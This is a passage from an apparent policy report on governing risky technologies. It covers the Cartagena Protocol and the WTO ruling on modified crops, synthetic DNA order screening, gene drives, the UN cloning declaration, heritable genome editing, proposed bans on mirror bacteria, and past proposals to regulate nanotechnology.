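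The protocol also lets a government refuse an organism when the science is unsettled. Its preamble reaffirms the "precautionary approach" of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not postpone action against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. Exporters fear that governments will use the clause to protect their own farmers, since no company can prove that a seed carries no risk. Importers reply that their fields and wild plants would bear the damage if the exporter were wrong.

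More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large farm exporters, have not. Brazil is the main large farm exporter that has joined. The effect of these countries' absence is limited because their companies, such as an American seed exporter, still have to obey the importing country's law. Their absence matters most where that law is weak, since the exporter's government has no duty under the protocol to make the company wait for consent. It also matters when exporters challenge a refusal as an illegal trade barrier.

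### Codex and the trade ruling

The exporters did join the Codex Alimentarius, the food-standards body that Hughes considered too weak. Under its 2003 guidelines, governments should assess each modified food before it goes on sale. Assessors compare it with the ordinary version and look for new toxins, new allergens and changes in nutrition. The guidelines do not cover harm to wildlife.

Codex standards are voluntary, but they carry more weight than Hughes acknowledged. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a food-safety measure that conforms to Codex standards is presumed lawful. A government that wants stricter protection generally has to justify it with a scientific risk assessment. The standards therefore help decide disputes that can end in trade penalties.

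The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe under the trade rules in 2003. The European Union had stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s, and six of its members had banned crops it had already approved. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused "undue delay". It also found that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments, even though there was enough evidence to carry out such assessments.

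Europe argued that the panel should take the Cartagena Protocol into account. The panel declined to treat it as binding in the dispute because the countries bringing the case had not joined it. By not joining, these exporters had limited the protocol's effect in the kind of dispute importers wanted it for.

The ruling left Europe's approval system in place and did not decide whether modified crops were safe. WTO rules also allow a government to take temporary precautions when evidence is insufficient, as long as it seeks more evidence and reviews its decision. In 2015 the European Union let its members restrict the cultivation of modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them did so.

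### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Modern laboratories often buy DNA instead of extracting it from organisms. A customer sends a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and the company makes the molecule. Screening means checking the customer and the order before delivery. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and a match leads to further questions. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, suppliers should verify every customer's identity under recent international, British, American and industry rules. If an order contains a worrying sequence, suppliers should also check that the buyer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it.

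The question of purpose also arises under the weapons treaties, but here suppliers ask it when someone places an order. A university laboratory developing a vaccine may receive the DNA after showing that it has a suitable project and permission to work with the germ, but an unknown buyer who cannot explain the order should not.

Large suppliers began screening voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added screening to ISO 20688-2, its standard for companies that make genes. The rules still differ in legal force:

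| Place | Main rule | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Binding on buyers with federal life-science funding, in full from October 2027 |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary, with ministers considering legislation |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would bind suppliers; ministers held a first debate in June |

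The American policy goes furthest in checking the checkers. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the previous framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, will set standards and verify the screening services. Suppliers must submit every order of at least 50 nucleotides to a verified service, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

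The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. A machine may run a job only if a verified service has authorised it, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. This control is close to the one George Church wanted and Hughes adopted in 2007, though it comes from US purchasing rules instead of a global regulator.

The rule applies only to buyers who spend federal research money, much as the 1976 guidelines bound only institutions that NIH funded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier and notes that major American synthesis companies support the idea. These companies have a commercial reason to support it, because careful suppliers now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

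Britain's position might also change. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that one option is to amend existing laws to make screening compulsory. In the European Union, ministers held their first debate on the proposed Biotech Act in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, argue for binding European rules. They cite a RAND Europe model in which compulsory screening brings benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. Such estimates depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions about the probability of a rare disaster, which nobody can measure well.

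Estimates of worldwide screening coverage differ widely depending on whether they measure market share or count suppliers. The industry consortium put coverage at about 80 per cent of commercial gene synthesis in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be roughly right, since the largest firms make most of the DNA and some smaller ones may screen without saying so. But market share is a poor guide to safety, because one dangerous order matters more than thousands of harmless ones.

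Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap to missing laws and the cost of screening, not to outright opposition. They would start with basic checks, cheap software and simple record-keeping, because suppliers in poorer countries may give up if they are first asked to adopt the most advanced system. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American market rules could spread screening without a treaty, since foreign firms would have to comply to sell there. This would work best on exporters and have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their home market.

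*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these targets would still leave gaps, so governments would also need laboratory controls and disease surveillance.

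### The dispute over engineered wild species

Some biologists want to alter wild animals and plants. Their most powerful tool is the gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive.

The arithmetic shows why people worry. Suppose 1 per cent of the gene copies in a mosquito population carry a perfect drive that does the insects no harm, and the mosquitoes mate at random. After *n* generations the share carrying the drive is:

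*1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ)*

The share reaches about 72 per cent after seven generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1 per cent. Real drives work less well than this, and insects can evolve resistance to them.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, and against invasive animals that threaten native species. Opponents fear that a gene drive could damage an ecosystem or cross a border, and that nobody could undo its release. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention declined to adopt a moratorium in 2016 and 2018, and asked for caution and case-by-case assessment instead.

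In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, considered two motions covering genetic engineering at its congress in Abu Dhabi. Motion 133 called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025) reports that more than 90 organisations supported a moratorium and warned of irreversible harm to ecosystems and livelihoods. Motion 87 proposed a policy under which members would judge uses of synthetic biology (a broad term that includes genetic engineering) case by case.

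The moratorium failed by one vote, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), which calls the result a betrayal of conservation's principles. The policy passed with 88 per cent, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation wins IUCN rejects moratorium adopts balanced synthetic biology framework* (2025). The votes differed so much that many members must have found case-by-case rules compatible with a pause. The Gene Drive Network's *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025), from a coalition that favours the research, welcomed the policy but said it was "not a blanket endorsement". IUCN's decisions do not bind governments. Two months before the votes, Burkina Faso had stopped a project that released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive.

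Both camps appeal to irreversible loss. Opponents argue that a released gene drive may be impossible to recall, while supporters reply that extinct birds cannot be brought back either and that a long moratorium on a malaria tool could lead to many deaths. The opponents' best argument is that the first field trial of a drive that spreads by itself might turn out to be the full release, whereas after Asilomar scientists began under strict containment and relaxed it as evidence arrived. Some researchers are therefore designing drives that die out after a few generations, which would allow a field trial before anyone made a permanent change.

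Consent is harder to arrange for modified mosquitoes than for modified maize seed. A seed exporter must wait for the importing country's decision, but mosquitoes can cross a border without anyone shipping them or notifying the other country. If a release may spread and cause significant harm abroad, the Cartagena Protocol requires the country where it happened to notify and consult the states at risk, but it does not give them a veto.

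## Human cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror life: attempts at narrow bans

Governments judge modified crops case by case, but many have wanted a complete ban on a few other uses of biology. The aim is to forbid one application and leave the research around it open. Diplomats tried this with human cloning, and scientists are now trying it with inherited changes to human genes and with mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet built.

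### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had put the cell's nucleus into an egg without its own nucleus, and the egg had grown into an embryo. A human embryo made this way could have two uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a womb to produce a child with almost the same genes as the donor. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, destroying it, and try to grow tissue that the donor's body would accept.

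Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it in 2001, and BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that all the members agreed on its terms. But the United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries insisted that the treaty also ban research cloning. Many of them regarded the embryo as a human life, and they feared that a narrow treaty would endorse creating embryos to destroy them. American officials also argued that once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop someone from implanting one.

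Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to keep research cloning legal, and neither side gave way. In November 2004 the General Assembly's legal committee abandoned the treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, according to the United Nations (2005). Fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it.

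The declaration asks states to prohibit all forms of cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments can read this as a ban on all cloning, or only on cloning they consider incompatible with those principles. South Africa's delegate called the ambiguity deliberate. China, India, France and Canada opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the text. Norway, which banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home, voted no because the text lacked consensus. Singapore complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked", while Costa Rica blamed a small group of states for rejecting every reference to human life.

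The wider bloc demanded bans on both reproductive and research cloning and got neither. Each activity that negotiators add to a ban brings in new opponents, and adding research cloning prevented a treaty that nearly every country would have signed. The bloc could answer that it preferred no treaty to one that allowed research cloning.

The failure has done little visible harm so far. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. Dozens of countries forbid reproductive cloning, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits it in the European states that joined. Few people want a genetic copy of themselves, and demand is lower still because cloned animals often die before or soon after birth.

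### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. Editing the blood cells of a sick adult does not affect that person's descendants, and regulators have approved such a treatment. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on heritable editing in 2015 (UN News, 2015), three years before anyone was known to have tried it.

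In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He had edited their embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical gain. A court jailed the scientist for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

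In March 2019 scientists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited children, but not on laboratory research. Countries would first allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* notes that Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the idea. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 appeal to pause recombinant DNA work, did not want a moratorium this time because he associated the word with rigid rules.

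The World Health Organization (WHO) published a governance framework for human genome editing in 2021 that relied on oversight instead of a new treaty. It advised governments on laws and ethical review, and recommended a public register of trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work. The framework is not legally binding, and WHO cannot punish a clinic or country that ignores it.

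On 27 May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their statement has no legal force, but many countries already prohibit the practice (Flinn, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The United States bans it indirectly through annual spending laws, which Congress has used since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials with edited embryos.

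Companies have nevertheless begun to enter the field. In October 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent disease safely. The next month the three organisations repeated their call. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) objects to commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice and to claims that the technology is ready. The organisations also have a commercial interest, because their members sell treatments for people already born and a scandal over edited babies could damage the industry.

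### A moratorium or licences

*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) defends the ten-year pause on grounds of medical need, safety and ethics. One danger is mosaicism, in which an embryo has a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A clinic can test only a few cells without harming the embryo, and those cells may not match the rest. Smith and Hunt also fear eugenics and greater inequality.

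The medical need for heritable editing depends on whether couples could select a healthy embryo instead. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. A clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. With six embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)⁶, or about one in 4,000. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, however, every embryo will inherit it, so selection cannot help. Few couples are in this position, but for them editing might be the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both.

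These couples are the best argument for licensing. In 2020 an international commission set up by American and British academies recommended limiting any first uses of heritable editing to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with few or no alternatives. Britain already licenses another inherited change. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, and doctors can replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Parliament legalised this in 2015, the fertility regulator must approve each case, and in 2025 doctors reported the first eight births. Britain's experience shows that a country can allow one narrow exception without permitting designer babies, though it is little guide to the safety of CRISPR because the method doesn't rewrite genes.

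A ten-year pause would give researchers time to make editing more accurate in animals and in embryos that nobody implants. It could not show how edited children fare over a lifetime, because that evidence can come only from edited children. In 2035 regulators would still have to decide whether to let the first families take the risk. The 2019 proposal handled this problem better than a fixed pause because it specified what a country would have to do before allowing heritable editing.

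Rules on human cloning and heritable genome editing don't need perfect compliance, since a rogue clinic could badly harm only a few children and perhaps their descendants. A ban on mirror life might have to be much stricter, because a single violation could cause a disaster.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. The two forms have the same parts, but one will not fit where the other does. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of both. The body's enzymes do not easily break these down, so a mirror-image drug might last longer. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not treat such molecules as a main concern, because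 they cannot reproduce.

A mirror bacterium would be a reproducing organism made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such an organism, warned in *Science* against making one. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), estimated that one was at least a decade away.

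The main worry about mirror bacteria is that they might evade the immune system. Immune cells recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria. Immune cells also cut foreign proteins into pieces and display the pieces, which helps to start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked.

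Outdoors, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also opposed creating weakened mirror bacteria, although biologists had relied on weakened strains after Asilomar. They argued that a weakened mirror bacterium could escape its safeguards through evolution or human error, and that someone could later remove those safeguards on purpose.

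David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is exaggerated. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. The WHO agrees that a few existing drugs might work and that scientists could develop more, but sees no practical way to protect every threatened species. The antibiotics are therefore more reassuring for hospital patients than for forests or wild animals. Perrin's point about immune responses matters more, because if animals and plants can fight off mirror bacteria, much of the predicted harm would not happen.

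Scientists can study that question with mirror molecules alone. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' account of an American workshop in September 2025, reports as one takeaway that significant evidence for judging the threat is missing.

### Meetings, recommendations and one rule

Scientists discussed the warning at a series of meetings. At a conference in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not be severely dangerous. Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further than the February statement and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's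 *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone can build such an organism.

This agreement is less independent than the number of meetings suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit advised by several scientists behind the 2024 warning, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe had paid for the earlier research, but GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the recent campaign has links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction. These links don't make the warning wrong, but they are a good reason for immunologists and ecologists outside the campaign to test it.

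The clearest rule on mirror life by late 2026 is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Issued on 20 July, it bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ more harmful in certain ways. Under a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive such funding must also report dangerous work paid for by other sponsors, but stopping privately funded research altogether would take new legislation.

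According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Experts quoted in the article warn that its limits on research with ordinary germs could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. As with cloning, a ban that many scientists support, in this case on mirror life, has become part of a broader measure that they dispute. If a later government repeals the policy because of that dispute, it could also end the mirror-life ban.

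### Which earlier research to stop

A ban on creating mirror organisms would leave open how close researchers may come to making one. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and cofounded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then be dangerous. American officials had made a similar argument about cloned embryos. Drawing the line too early, however, would block useful drugs.

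| Proposed limit | What it would leave open | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No work intended to create a mirror organism | Work on mirror molecules for other purposes | Researchers with other aims could still bring the organism closer |
| No mirror DNA approaching the size of a whole genome | Short pieces for drugs and research | Regulators would have to choose a maximum size |
| No mirror ribosomes | Mirror molecules made by chemical methods | It might rule out a cheaper way to make drugs |

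The sharpest disagreement is about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the structures in every cell that assemble proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also supply an essential part of a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody build one but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, while Joel Schneider pointed out that there might still be large technical obstacles to getting from a mirror ribosome to a living organism. Another participant, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

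Adamala and colleagues would forbid complete sets of mirror genes or proteins and consider monitoring sales of some mirror DNA components. They want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for other purposes, and they think most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue. The American policy names only the mirror organism, so it does not resolve the dispute over ribosomes.

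### The advantage of banning early

Adam Day of the United Nations University told the GESDA meeting that regulators often take a technology seriously only after markets have come to depend on it. By then, companies have sales to protect and governments may have weapons they are unwilling to give up, as in the nuclear talks of 1946. A ban on mirror bacteria would not require any company to give up a product or any army to give up a weapon. According to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be trying to make mirror bacteria now, although American, European and Chinese funders supported such projects in the past.

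States also have little military reason to want a mirror bacterium. If the warning is right, it could spread back to the country that released it and infect its people and crops. That risk would not deter the rare individual who wants to destroy everything, so controls on suppliers might matter as much as promises by governments.

Banning mirror bacteria early means acting under uncertainty, but little would be lost if the ban proved unnecessary. Oehm describes them as "not very useful, but very dangerous". If Perrin is right about the danger, a ban would deprive the world of one possible way to manufacture molecules that chemists can make by other means, whereas if Adamala and colleagues are right, allowing the work could cause irreversible damage. The same reasoning gives much less support to a permanent ban on embryo editing, because some families would lose their only chance of a healthy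 child related to both parents.

States have agreed on an early, narrow ban before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them on any scale. It left rangefinders and other military lasers legal. Such a ban may hold partly because few people want what it forbids, as with cloned babies. A ban on mirror bacteria would be harder to maintain if they became cheap to make or if someone found a profitable use for them.

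The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one to manufacture drugs. Some experts have suggested using the convention to ban all research on mirror cells, but its members have struggled to agree on much smaller changes. The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders. As in 1974, pledges could work while only a few laboratories have the skills. Governments would need binding laws before the work became easy enough for others to attempt.

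## Nanotechnology: the treaty that was never negotiated

Like mirror bacteria, the self-copying machines that Joy feared do not exist. But "nanotechnology" also refers to materials that people use every day, and for about ten years engineers, lawyers and campaigners argued over rules for both at once.

Nanotechnology in the everyday sense means working with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Manufacturers put such particles in sunscreens, tyres, paints and wound dressings. These particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. They can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, which makes them promising for delivering drugs but worries toxicologists.

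Drexler's more ambitious idea was molecular manufacturing, in which the assemblers that Joy feared would build products molecule by molecule. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that no law of physics forbids this, and by 1990 researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in single xenon atoms. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought Drexler's machines could never work, because mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to handle individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines, but molecular manufacturing remains speculative.

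### The grey goo calculations

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem. The idea of self-reproducing machines was older, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

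Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, begins *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) by estimating that the simplest machine able to feed on living things would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine and its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in just over two hours.

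Distance would slow them down a little. Replicators carried by the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Heat is a much stronger limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules, so converting the world's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the planet warmed by 4°C, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more into space than it does now. To keep the warming to that level, the replicators would have to spread their work over:

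*5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months*

Faster replicators would heat the planet more, so people would notice them sooner. Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would leave time to respond.

The figure of 20 months depends on how much heat the machines give off. Drexler thought that very efficient ones might give off only a thousandth as much, in which case they could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. But he also calculates that a swarm of replicators that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide could block 1 per cent of the sunlight, the point at which he expects instruments to detect it, in less than two days. It could block nearly all of the sunlight about three and a half hours later.

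His remedy is a fleet of defensive machines, launched from a million sites, that would sweep the air with fine nets. Early detection would therefore help only if someone had already built these defences, using technology as advanced as the attacker's. For this reason, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Reynolds's objection that a ban would mainly delay the defenders.

Freitas thought an accident very unlikely, because a machine that could eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to design. In a 2004 paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American research group, went further and argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They said a fixed factory using chemicals that people supplied would be simpler and more efficient, and could not survive in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*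 (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. Mike Treder, the center's director, made a similar point in *Grey Goo in Perspective* (2004), a press release about Phoenix and Drexler's paper.

Drexler still accepted that physics allows runaway replicators. His new designs reduced the danger of an accident, but someone could still build replicators on purpose or use a molecular factory to make weapons.

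### Proposals for a pause, a code and a single programme

ETC Group was as worried about particles already on sale as about future machines, and in 2002 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Hughes described its aim more broadly, as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, and Marchant and Sylvester, in *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), reported that several groups wanted a "total moratorium" until the technology was proven safe. Unlike a pause in commercial production, a halt to research would stop the safety tests that could justify ending it.

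Marchant and Sylvester, both law professors at Arizona State University, object that a strict version of the precautionary principle would never permit the first experiment with any new technology, because uncertainty is greatest before anyone has made it. They add that at least nineteen versions of the principle exist and that none specifies how much evidence of safety is enough. Their argument is much weaker against a pause in sales. Drug companies, for example, stay in business even though they have to test their products before selling them.

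Some environmentalists also had doubts about the proposed moratorium. A 2003 report for Greenpeace called it "unpractical and probably damaging", according to Reynolds, but warned that governments might impose one anyway if the industry did not regulate itself.

The Foresight Institute drafted guidelines for nanotechnology developers at a workshop in 1999. They prohibited machines able to replicate in the wild, discouraged designs that could evolve, and asked developers to make every replicator traceable. Insurers could give discounts to firms that complied. Developers would share the manufacturing technology only with "responsible actors" who had accepted the guidelines, but nobody had the authority to decide who was responsible.

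Treder and Phoenix wanted much tighter control. They favoured a single international programme that would develop molecular manufacturing before anyone else and then distribute sealed factories that could make only approved products. The plan resembled the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but it would have been harder to enforce because a rival project might need only a few ordinary laboratories. The programme would also have had to guard its designs indefinitely, since anyone who copied a factory without its locks could make whatever they liked.

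### Prohibition, military secrecy or modest regulation

Reynolds compared three policies in 2003. He rejected the first, prohibition, because of the four obstacles described earlier, including the difficulty of defining nanotechnology.

The second was to keep the research inside the military. The government would draw scientists into classified projects and treat some discoveries as secret from the moment anyone made them, as American law did with nuclear weapons. Reynolds gives the example of a scientist who had left the atomic programme and in 1953 asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe, because he had done calculations in his own laboratory that he thought should be secret. He no longer had a security clearance, so the law had forbidden him to do the calculations.

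Reynolds thought military secrecy would make nanotechnology more dangerous, since open civilian research exposes faults that a closed programme would miss. Secrecy might also leave the Pentagon in control of cures for cancer and old age. He could have added that one country's secrecy would not bind its rivals, which would probably respond with secret programmes of their own, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

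He preferred the third policy, modest regulation of open civilian research, based on the American rules for genetic engineering. Laboratories would physically contain any replicators and make them dependent on materials not found in nature. Governments could control exports and license people to do the riskiest work. Designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions, so that a copying error would produce nonsense instead of a working mutant.

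Reynolds wanted these rules to stay modest because strict ones can backfire. He writes that American standards for workplace poisons were so demanding that officials had regulated only ten substances.

Reynolds believed that regulation could steer nanotechnology but not stop it. So far, molecular manufacturing has stalled without a ban. The technical problems were very hard, and governments spent most of their nanotechnology budgets on materials, electronics and medicine. Funding decisions can evidently hold back a technology that still needs expensive basic research, though this might not work once companies see a profit in it.

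### The proposed framework convention

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester set out the most detailed plan for a treaty in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, first published in 2006. They wanted flexible, official international rules that did not depend on data regulators lacked. A framework convention is a treaty that starts with general duties and adds detailed protocols later. Marchant and Sylvester had suggested beginning with even less formal steps, such as shared research and codes of conduct.

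For example, suppose scientists suspected that a type of carbon nanotube, a tiny hollow fibre, damaged the lungs as asbestos does. Governments could respond in stages:

1. Regulators and companies share their test results, agree on how to measure the fibres and adopt voluntary codes for handling them.
2. Governments sign a framework convention. It obliges them to report what their factories make and to support research, and it sets up a scientific committee and a regular conference of members. It does not yet limit anyone's exposure.
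3. The committee finds that the fibres are harmful, and the conference negotiates a protocol with a binding limit for workplaces. The limit applies to the states that ratify the protocol.
4. New evidence shows that the limit is too high, and the members tighten it by changing a technical annex instead of negotiating another treaty.

Abbott and colleagues took ideas from five existing arrangements, only some of which were true framework conventions.

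| Model | How it worked | Lesson for nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Members reported their emissions and met regularly, and they added binding targets for rich countries in 1997 | Build the institutions while the science is uncertain |
| World trade agreement (GATT), 1947 | Members accepted a principle of equal treatment and negotiated the details over fifty years | Start with principles and a place to negotiate |
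| Tobacco convention, 2003 | It included firm duties from the start, such as health warnings, and over 150 states ratified it within about three years | A framework can contain some real obligations and still attract members |
| European Union water directive, 2000 | Governments had to involve the public in planning | Consult the people affected |
| ICANN, which manages internet addresses, 1998 | A private body made decisions with public consequences, and critics questioned its right to do so | Do not leave regulation to a private body |

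They argued that agreement would be easier while the technology was young. Limiting greenhouse gases means changing established industries and dividing blame for past emissions, but rules for nanotechnology would mostly apply to products that did not exist yet. They also thought governments would not have time to build the institutions after an accident.

It is also harder to persuade governments to accept a treaty when the technology is new. Marchant and Sylvester themselves found it hard to imagine governments negotiating environmental bans over risks that were still hypothetical. A framework convention requires much less of governments than a ban, so it is easier to sign, but it also lets them appear active while doing very little. Two legal advisers to the World Health Organization had warned of this when they recommended the tobacco convention. They said the main drawbacks were delay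 and weaker pressure for real action. Abbott and colleagues conceded that the climate convention had not been "an overwhelming substantive success".

The journal that reprinted the proposal in 2008 also published three replies. The lawyer Lynn Bergeson liked the idea and thought the question might be when to pursue it. Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth wanted a moratorium first, because he thought the risks too great to wait for a convention. In *Comment One on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Rejeski pointed out that officials from many countries had been meeting since 2004 to discuss responsible nanotechnology. They had tried to write a simple code of conduct, but after four years had produced no binding code or agreement.

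Governments never opened negotiations on a nanotechnology convention. Kenneth Abbott later broadened the idea in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, which proposes one framework for emerging technologies, including robotics and synthetic biology.

### The rules that governments adopted

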